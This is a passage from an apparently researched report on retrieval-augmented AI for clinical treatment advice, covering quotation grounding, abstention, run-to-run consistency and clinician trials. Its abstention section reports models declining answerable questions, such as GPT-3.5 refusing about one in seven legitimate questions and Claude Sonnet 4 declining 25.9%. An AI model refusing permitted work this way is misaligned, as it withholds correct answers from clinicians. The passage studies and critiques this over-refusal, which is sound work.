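A compromise is to let the model write the answer and attach a verbatim quotation to each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 generated questions about four American guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

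Most of the unsupported details were additions to the quoted text. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation included only the dose. The missing evidence was usually in the text the model had read. When another model searched that text for better quotations, the supported share of Claude Opus 5's claims rose to 85.1%. The claims were mostly grounded in what the model had read, but a clinician could not have confirmed them from the quotations alone.

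### Declining to answer

Researchers describe abstention by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If it declines 30, including 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong, its risk falls from 20% to 7%, but clinicians lose 15 correct answers.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, 2026) measured unnecessary refusals on 109 questions that patients and caregivers might ask. GPT-3.5 sorted the questions before any search. It declined all 26 that were too risky or outside the documents, but it also declined 8 of 66 factual questions and 4 of 17 requests for general advice, or about one in seven of those it should have answered. Several of the wrongly declined questions were about drugs, such as whether patients can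 take ACE inhibitors, a common heart treatment, with food. A system for treatment recommendations would often get such questions.

Newer models can also be too cautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a general test of how models use retrieved text, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 25.9% of the questions it could have answered. It detected every contradiction between sources, while many other models followed one source despite the conflict. The Oxford antibiotic chatbot also left some questions unanswered, yet it often failed to identify questions that its guidelines didn't cover.

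Giving a model the option to abstain doesn't ensure that it declines the questions it would get wrong. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the small model Qwen3-14B scored 47.8% on medical questions without that option. With it, the model declined 22.2% of the questions and its score fell to 37.2%. If the second score counts refusals as wrong, the model was correct on about 48% of the questions it did answer, so it gave up correct answers without lowering its error rate on the rest.

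Expressions of doubt can be just as uninformative, because a warning on every answer doesn't help a clinician find the wrong ones. All 18 answers that Hambrick and colleagues collected from Claude contained an expression of uncertainty, although about 69% of its doses agreed with the literature.

A better test examines what the answer depends on. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that breaks a scientific question into conditions and checks each against the evidence before deciding whether to answer. This reduced errors on biomedical questions when the system answered a moderate share of them. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) instead scores each question on how well it fits the system's scope, and the system declines or refers those that fit poorly. A question about levofloxacin in pneumonia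 would probably fit well, so this score might not reveal that the patient's weight was missing.

Checking the conditions separately would also let the system give a partial answer. For the invented patient, it could recommend levofloxacin, explain that it needs her weight to calculate the dose, and leave the dose blank until someone enters her weight.

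## Whether the same patient gets the same recommendation

Grounding does not guarantee that a patient gets the same recommendation twice. Retrieved text gives the model a dose to copy, which should reduce variation. But rewording a question adds variation because it often changes which passages the search returns. No study appears to have tested whether hybrid search makes treatment recommendations more consistent than keyword or embedding search alone. The closest comparison, on COVID-19 papers, measured only the search results.

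### Where the variation comes from

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* separates two ideas. Repeatability is agreement under identical conditions, such as submitting the same record twice. Reproducibility is agreement when conditions change in a specified way, such as when another doctor words the question differently. Several parts of a grounded system can affect one or both:

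| Source of variation | Example | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model picks a different word on the second run | May reduce it, because the passage states the dose |
| Reworded question | "Levaquin" replaces "levofloxacin" | Adds to it if the search returns other passages |
| Passage order | General advice moves ahead of the dosing table | Adds it, unless software sorts the passages |
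| Approximate vector search | The search misses a passage it found before | Could add it |
| Updated index | New passages push an old one out of the top ten | Adds it, sometimes for good reason |

Developers can reduce randomness in a model's answers by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word, but the answers may still differ. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* cites experiments in which commercial models gave different responses even with a fixed random seed, and recommends running a locked version of a model on local computers.

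Approximate vector search can be reproducible. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) built several kinds of index five times each with fixed random seeds, and every rebuild returned the same documents in the same order. When they added 1,980 web documents to an index of 7,920, about 80% of the original top 50 results remained. This is roughly what one would expect, since the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection. A monthly BNF update changes a far smaller share of the collection. Switching to another embedding model had a larger effect, as any two of the three models tested shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results.

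The documents that remained after the update kept their relative order, because the similarity between a query and a document doesn't depend on other documents. Hybrid search doesn't guarantee a stable order. Suppose passage X ranks first by keyword and third by embedding, while passage Y ranks second by keyword and first by embedding. With k at 60, reciprocal rank fusion gives Y a score of 0.0325 and X a score of 0.0323. If an update adds two passages that rank between X and Y in the keyword list only, Y drops to fourth in that list and its score falls to 0.0320, which puts it below X even though neither passage has changed.

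With a frozen index, most of the variation comes from the language model. In *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026) used GPT-5 to date events, such as the start of treatment, in the records of 20 cancer patients. Over three runs, the embedding search returned almost identical evidence, but only 86% to 92% of the dates agreed to within 30 days.

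Search results vary more when the model writes its own queries. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) compared repeated runs of a company's question-answering system and found that they diverged mostly when the system planned its searches.

### Agreement over five runs

Suppose a system receives the invented pneumonia patient's record five times. Under the invented dose rule, she should receive 500 mg of levofloxacin once, then 250 mg twice a day.

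| Run | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Levofloxacin, 500 mg once, then 250 mg twice a day |
| 4 | Levofloxacin, 500 mg twice a day |
| 5 | Levofloxacin as in run 1, plus hydrocortisone |

One measure of consistency is the share of pairs of runs that name the same drugs and doses:

agreement = matching pairs / all pairs

Five runs make ten pairs. Only the three pairs among runs 1, 2 and 3 match, so agreement is 3/10, or 30%.

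Another measure is the average overlap between the sets of drugs, ignoring dose. For two sets A and B, the overlap (also called Jaccard similarity) is:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two runs is the number of drugs named in both divided by the number named in at least one. Runs 1 to 4 each name only levofloxacin, so the six pairs among them score 1. Run 5 names levofloxacin and one other drug, so its four pairs with the other runs score 0.5. The mean over all ten pairs is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.8.

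The overlap of 0.8 makes the recommendations look more consistent than they are, because it doesn't account for the doubled dose in run 4. It also gives run 5 half credit, even though that run adds a corticosteroid that NICE warns against combining with levofloxacin. Agreement on drug and dose is more useful for prescribing, provided the software treats "every 12 hours" and "twice a day" as the same.

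Both measures can favor a system that is consistently wrong. A system that never retrieves the kidney rule and recommends 500 mg twice a day in all five runs has an agreement of 100% and an overlap of 1. The system in the table was right in three of five runs, but a hospital that chose on consistency alone would pick the system that was always wrong.

### Twenty-one cases, three times each

*Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* (Sarvari, 2025) describes a repeated test of treatment planning. The system uses "generation-assisted" retrieval, in which GPT-4.1 first lists the diagnoses that could explain the patient's record. An embedding search then retrieves four passages for each diagnosis from StatPearls, a collection of peer-reviewed medical articles, and GPT-4.1 writes a plan from them.

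Medically qualified members of the team wrote 21 cases, and the system ran each one three times. A language model checked that each plan suited the patient and that its references were correct, properly formatted and not duplicated. Of the 63 plans, 62 (98.4%) passed every check. In the one that failed, citation 3 came before citation 2.

The paper calls the system highly reproducible, but the test did not compare the three plans for each patient with one another. If one plan recommended levofloxacin and the next doxycycline, both could pass. The first step could also produce a different list of diagnoses each time, which could change the passages retrieved. The study included a comparison system only for a separate tool that assigns billing codes, not for treatment plans. It used only embedding search, so it provides no evidence about hybrid retrieval.

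### Other meanings of "consistency"

Some papers use "consistency" to mean agreement with a reference prescription. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Clinical Consistency Rate" of 82% for a system that recommends painkillers in an emergency department. A recommendation counted as consistent if it matched either the doctor's actual prescription or the treatment of a similar past patient; 61% matched the doctor's prescription. The rate doesn't measure whether the system would give the same recommendation on a second run. Zhang, Li and colleagues also claim improved consistency for their antibiotic system, but their F1 scores measure agreement with physicians' choices.

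*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) uses a different measure, how often a model's answer stayed the same after the researchers added retrieval. GPT-5 mini kept its answer in about 88% of 1,680 cases and GPT-4.1 nano in 61%. A changed answer can be an improvement, since retrieval is supposed to correct wrong answers.

### Repeating the same question

Tests that repeat the same question have produced very different results. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI advice on cancer treatment, cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's responses for 362 breast cancer patients were fully consistent. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The patients differed between the studies, so the gap may not come from the models alone. Both models are also now old.

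*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) ran two small models three times at a temperature of 0.1, with and without retrieval, and found almost no difference in consistency. Retrieval raised agreement between runs from 99.7% to 99.9% for one model and left it at 99.2% for the other. The low temperature and small number of answer options left hardly any inconsistency for retrieval to remove, whereas free-text recommendations can vary in many more ways.

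Average scores can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on questions about hospital patients, such as which clinical service a patient would need next. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but 30% to 75% of questions got the same answer in all five runs, depending on the benchmark and on whether the model searched for the evidence itself or was given it. Often the answer changed without changing the score, as happens when one wrong answer replaces another.

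*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) ran several systems ten times on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Agreement with experts had a standard deviation of 0.5 points when the model received the full record and 0.9 to 2.2 points for the three systems that retrieved parts of it. Retrieval may have added some variation, but these figures also don't show how many individual answers changed.

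Checking answers after they are written also gives results that vary between runs. Masimov and colleagues ran their cardiology system three times, and only about 12% of the errors it flagged were flagged in all three runs, while more than half were flagged in just one. Each run started with a newly written answer, so some errors may have gone unflagged in other runs because those answers didn't contain them.

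### When earlier questions change the search

The clearest evidence that retrieval can add variation comes from *RAG in clinical practice*. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) sent a single question, about drugs to prevent blood clots after heart bypass surgery, 100 times to a system that searched a European heart guideline with embeddings and answered using GPT-5 mini at temperature zero. Another model judged whether the retrieved text supported each answer.

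Five of the 100 answers contained unsupported statements when there was no earlier conversation, and 40 did after ten earlier questions and answers on related topics. If two answers were picked at random from the same group, exactly one of them would contain unsupported statements about 10% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second.

The researchers traced the change mainly to the search, which used the conversation as well as the new question. In their example, the system first found the advice for bypass patients. After ten exchanges, it found advice for stent patients instead, and the model added a strength of recommendation that the passage didn't give.

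Jung and colleagues propose searching with only the latest question. That would work here because the question made sense on its own. A follow-up such as "And if her kidneys are poor?" makes sense only with the earlier conversation, so the system would first have to rewrite it as a full question. The experiment covered one question and one system, so the 40% is not a general error rate.

### Rewording the question

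*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the effect of the search from that of the model. The researchers had a language model reword general-knowledge questions from six benchmarks. An embedding search found five Wikipedia passages for each version, and Llama 3.1 8B answered with random sampling switched off.

The passages for two versions overlapped by only 27% to 52% on average, depending on the benchmark. (Two sets of five passages that share two have an overlap of 2/8, or 25%.) A language model scored the agreement between answers at 48% to 78%. When every version received the same passages, agreement rose to between 68% and 89%. Using the same passages thus removed a quarter to a half of the disagreement, and the rest came from how the model responded to the wording.

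The team then trained the model by rewarding it for giving similar answers to different versions of a question. With this reward and another for accuracy, agreement on one benchmark rose from 78% to 91%.

Live web search seems to be even less stable. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) studied product recommendations and reports average overlaps of 0.29 and 0.14 between the brands recommended when requests were reworded. Even when the wording stayed the same, the websites retrieved on different runs overlapped by 0.40 to 0.74. A hospital that searches a fixed set of guidelines avoids this variation between identical searches, but rewording a request can still change the recommendation.

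### Keyword, embedding and hybrid search

Merging keyword and embedding searches could make results steadier or less steady. If a clinician changes "levofloxacin" to "Levaquin", the keyword list may change completely while the embedding list stays much the same. The merged list would then probably change less than the keyword list but more than the embedding list.

*Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (Prajapati, Atilla and Sac, 2026) tested sparse, dense and hybrid search on reworded questions. Claude Sonnet rewrote 50 expert questions in three styles, and each method searched 171,332 papers for relevant ones. The sparse method was SPLADE, which, unlike BM25, can also match related words that the text doesn't contain. The hybrid method merged the sparse and dense results by reciprocal rank fusion. The maximum score is 1, which means the most relevant papers came first.

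| Wording | Sparse | Dense | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| Conversational | 0.704 | 0.690 | 0.763 |
| Semi-technical | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| Keywords | 0.732 | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.113 |

Hybrid search scored highest for every wording, but the gap between its best and worst wordings was as large as for the other two methods. These scores measure only ranking quality, so two wordings can get the same score even when they retrieve entirely different papers.

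*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) also reworded its questions about business documents. BM25 scored 60% to 64% and embedding search 50% to 52%. The comparison did not include a merged search or measure whether the answers to different wordings agreed.

Isolating the effect of hybrid search would require clinicians to word each case in several ways and one model to answer every version using keyword, embedding and hybrid search in turn. Researchers would count how often the recommended drug and dose stayed the same across wordings, and how often they were correct. They would then repeat the test, giving the model the same passages for every wording of a case, to measure how much of the disagreement came from the search.

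## Evidence from clinicians and hospitals

Researchers have tested few of these systems with clinicians at work, and hardly any in patient care. In one small randomized simulation, all 15 prescribers with a guideline chatbot wrote accurate antibiotic prescriptions, compared with 7 of 15 who had the guidelines as PDFs. But another study found dosing errors in OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool that hundreds of thousands of American clinicians use. Neither study separates the effect of hybrid search from that of keyword or embedding search alone.

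### How few studies involve clinical work

The review by Zhao and colleagues shows that researchers rarely go beyond offline evaluation. In an offline evaluation, they test the system on stored questions and cases, and nobody uses it in clinical work or in a trial of such work.

| What the study did | Studies (of 157) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the system only offline | 140 | 89.2% |
| Ran a workflow pilot or user study | 17 | 10.8% |
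| Ran a prospective clinical study | 2 | 1.3% |
| Monitored the system in real use | 3 | 1.9% |
| Evaluated retrieval separately | 47 | 29.9% |
| Checked answers against the retrieved text | 41 | 26.1% |
| Included a formal measure of safety | 45 | 28.7% |
| Checked that sources were real and supported the answer | 12 | 7.6% |
| Tested how the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |

The categories overlap, and all the prospective studies and real deployments are among the 17 pilots and user studies. The shares may also make the field look better tested than it is, because Zhao and colleagues searched for words such as "evaluation" and "benchmarking" and left out any system without a reported test. But they covered only English-language publications up to May 14, 2026, so they would have missed hospitals' unpublished tests.

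The other 110 studies did not evaluate retrieval separately, so their developers could not easily tell whether a wrong dose came from the search or from the model. The scoring is often hard to judge too, because only 26 of the 94 studies that used human raters reported how well the raters agreed, and only 15 of the 41 that used an LLM judge reported any step to control its bias.

### Forty-five prescribers and a hospital's antibiotic guidelines

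Ask Eolas is a chatbot inside the Eolas app, which staff in about 80% of English hospitals use to read local guidelines. The app on its own displays the hospital's approved guidance and does not calculate scores such as pneumonia severity, according to *A mixed methods evaluation of an antimicrobial prescribing clinical decision support system*. The chatbot finds extracts from the same guidelines and writes a short answer with links to them.

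In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 staff at a large London teaching hospital to three groups of 15. One group used the hospital's guidelines as PDFs, another used the ordinary app and the third used Ask Eolas. The participants were 16 consultants, 17 less senior doctors, 9 pharmacists and 3 prescribing nurses. They worked through simulated cases on video calls.

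To count as accurate, a prescription had to specify the right antibiotic, route, dose and duration, and account for local bacteria and resistance. Any mistake made it inaccurate, even nine days of treatment instead of ten.

| Group | Accurate prescriptions | 95% confidence interval | Median confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF guidelines | 7 of 15 (47%) | 21% to 73% | 72 |
| Eolas app | 9 of 15 (60%) | 32% to 84% | 68 |
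| Ask Eolas | 15 of 15 (100%) | 78% to 100% | 94 |

The first two intervals are from the paper, and the third comes from applying the standard exact method to 15 successes out of 15. A perfect score in such a small group is therefore compatible with a true error rate of about one in five.

The paper also overstates the strength of its comparisons. It gives a p-value below 0.001 for Ask Eolas against each of the other groups, using Fisher's exact test. This test asks how often chance alone would divide the errors so unevenly. The PDF and Ask Eolas groups made eight errors between them, all in the PDF group. The probability of that is:

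C(15, 8) / C(30, 8) = 6,435 / 5,852,925 = 0.0011

C(n, 8) is the number of ways to choose 8 people from n. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles the probability to 0.002. The same calculation for the app, with six errors, gives 0.017. Ask Eolas still did significantly better than both, but the evidence that it beats the app is much weaker than the paper reports.

Waldock and colleagues calculate that one more prescription would be accurate for every 1.9 clinicians who switched from PDFs to Ask Eolas. This is 1 divided by the gap in accuracy of 53 percentage points. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about 22 to 75 points, which corresponds to a range of 1.3 to 4.5 clinicians.

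Most of the errors in the PDF group were wrong doses or durations, often because people misread complicated flowcharts or nested text. A tool that finds the right line and restates it could plausibly prevent such mistakes. But the all-or-nothing scoring doesn't show how many of the errors could have harmed a patient.

The circumstances also favored a good result. The researchers recruited by emailing users of the app, and they acknowledge that their findings may be a best case among motivated people. The design included a high-complexity stage, but the paper's discussion describes the cases as non-complex and says clinicians would be expected to follow the guideline in them. The Ask Eolas group chose a treatment before seeing the chatbot's answer. Reconsidering a case can catch slips whatever the second source is, so this step may have contributed to the perfect score.

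The trial compared ways of consulting a guideline. No group used an ungrounded chatbot, so the trial can't show how much grounding reduced errors. The paper describes the search as semantic and does not compare it with keyword search.

The five authors list affiliations with Imperial College London, its partner hospital trust, a patient safety research group and University College London. None lists an affiliation with Eolas Medical, the company behind the app. Someone independent of the development team administered the usability and workload questionnaires. However, affiliations do not establish who funded the study or whether an author has other ties to the company.

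### Medication errors in OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from medical literature and cites its sources. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested it on questions about drug treatment. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the tool's mistakes included a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. It also answered a question about managing a miscarriage with a summary of research that did not apply.

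The study also examined how OpenEvidence summarized the sources it cited. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin librarians' group, describes inaccuracies in these summaries as well as in the answers, and notes that earlier research had largely overlooked them. If a tool misdescribes a paper it cites, it has found the paper but misread it, so better retrieval alone would not have corrected all the errors.

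Both stages may have contributed to the miscarriage answer, with the search returning research on the wrong patients and the model using it anyway. The dose error is harder to trace, because a high dose might come from a passage about another use of the drug, from a correct passage that the model miscopied, or from the model's training. Someone testing a commercial product from outside can read the answer and its citations, but usually can't inspect every passage that the search returned. These examples show that such errors happen, but they don't show how often.

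The sources OpenEvidence cites appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, gave the tool 150 standardized prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, although three abstracts had attribution errors. This is a clear improvement on the older models that Kim and colleagues tested, which often cited made-up sources when they answered without searching for sources. But Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the sources supported the claims, which is where the Wisconsin team found problems.

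A larger dispute is whether specialized medical tools are better than general ones at all. Researchers at NYU Langone Health tested two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against advanced versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on three sets of clinical questions, and found that the clinical tools did worse (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" flaws in their methods (AusDoc, *‘Irredeemable flaws’*).

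That reply concerned the NYU study, not the Wisconsin one. The NYU result is also weak evidence about retrieval, whichever side is right. The products differ in their underlying models as well as their sources, so a tool limited to clinical literature could perform worse because its model is weaker.

OpenEvidence has changed since the Wisconsin team tested it. The team's paper was out by June 2026, and *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company released three new models for clinicians in September. Another of its models, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA. The newer models may not repeat the published errors. However, MedQA is multiple-choice, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model will write the right dose without options to choose from.

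### From a website to the patient record

On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced that every American hospital could connect its electronic records to the company's tool for free, according to Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. The company had already tried this at several large centers, including Cedars-Sinai, Johns Hopkins and NYU Langone, according to a Taiwanese news report, 康 (2026), in *OpenEvidence 推免費電子病歷整合服務 全美醫院皆可串接*. The report also cites research in JAMA showing that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to more than 703,000 in June 2026, and says that over 65% of American doctors use the tool.

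The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) has had OpenEvidence inside its record system since March 2026. Clinicians sign in with their usual hospital account and type a question in ordinary language, according to UTMB (2026). The hospital reports strong growth in users and questions.

Access to the record could prevent some dosing errors, such as those caused by assuming a patient's weight. But as convenience leads more doctors to use the system, the same small error rate affects more patients.

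### 14,910 conversations in one hospital

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025), by a researcher at the Université Catholique de Louvain, describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its record system. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, on the hospital's own computers. It draws on patients' records, internal and regional clinical documents, and medical literature.

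In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the system, and 64% of them used it every day. The hospital then offered it to all staff. Over five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least once a week.

Physicians in the pilot averaged about 17 conversations each in a month. After the wider launch, users averaged 14.5 conversations over five months, or about three a month. This average understates how much regular users relied on the assistant because it includes people who joined late. Even so, the difference suggests that hospitals should not predict general use from a small pilot group.

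These figures are good evidence that a hospital can run such a system itself and that many staff return to it, but they don't show that its treatment advice is correct. Summarizing records, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of the pilot conversations, and similar tasks were the most common after the launch, so treatment recommendations may have been a small part of the total.

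High usage doesn't show that the answers are accurate either. If 2% of the conversations, or about 300, contained a serious error that nobody noticed, the usage figures would be the same. Yuksel's summary concludes that hospitals can integrate language models safely, but showing that the advice is safe would require checking the answers or following the patients.

A hospital also cannot rely on users to report errors. Users sent less feedback after the pilot, which Yuksel attributes to their use of the system becoming routine. Complaints may therefore fall even if the system makes as many mistakes as before, and Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring.

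Pharmacists could also review a random sample of conversations. If they checked 300 and found no serious errors, the true rate would probably be below about 1%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, but 1% of 14,910 conversations is still 149. If only one conversation in ten concerned treatment, the sample would include about 30 of those and the limit for treatment advice would be 10%, so the hospital would need to sample treatment questions separately.

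### Whether clinicians check the citations

Citations are supposed to let clinicians catch the errors that remain, but this works only if they open the citations, read the relevant part and notice the problem. Waldock and colleagues recorded on video how participants used Ask Eolas's citations. They report that participants regularly engaged with the citations, but their results don't include how often anyone opened one.

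The trial provides some evidence that citations increase trust. One participant said the direct links "helped me trust the answer", and the Ask Eolas group was much more confident than the others. But the whole interface differed between the groups, so the links may not have caused the difference in confidence. The group's confidence was also justified, because every prescription was accurate.

The trial can't settle whether citations raise trust in wrong answers, because no participant in the Ask Eolas group ended up with a wrong prescription. In the other groups, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The PDF users were slightly more confident than the app users, though fewer of them prescribed accurately.

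An experiment on over-reliance would deliberately include wrong answers. Researchers would show clinicians the same answers, randomly with or without citations, and count how often the clinicians accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. This would take far more than 15 people per group. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of wrong answers accepted would take about 350 judgments of wrong answers per group, and more if each clinician judged several.

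Citations could increase or decrease the number of errors that reach patients. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. Without citations, clinicians feel uneasy about 10 of the 50 and look them up, so 40 errors reach patients. With citations, all of them real, clinicians trust the tool more and check answers only through the links. They open the decisive source for 20% of the wrong answers and spot the error in 80% of those cases, so they catch 8 errors (50 × 0.2 × 0.8) and 42 reach patients.

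The number of citations makes checking them harder. Lotan and colleagues examined 4,979 citations from 150 prompts, an average of 33 per prompt. At 30 seconds per source, opening all 33 would take more than 16 minutes, which few doctors have during a consultation. A clinician who opens only one or two has to guess which sources matter most.

Some errors also survive even when the clinician opens the right source:

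| Problem in the answer | What the clinician finds on opening the citation |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The error is obvious |
| The source gives a different dose | The error is visible if the clinician reads the right line |
| The study covered different patients | The error is visible only if the clinician checks who took part |
| The dose needs adjusting, but the rule is in another document | The source appears to confirm the answer |
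| The guideline has since changed | The source appears to confirm the answer unless its date is clear |

Showing only verbatim guideline text saves the clinician from opening a link but doesn't solve the last two problems. In the invented pneumonia case, a careful doctor who checked the levofloxacin dose against the NICE table could become more confident in a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys. To prevent this, the system would have to show what the cited row leaves out, for instance by placing the note about kidney function beside the dose.
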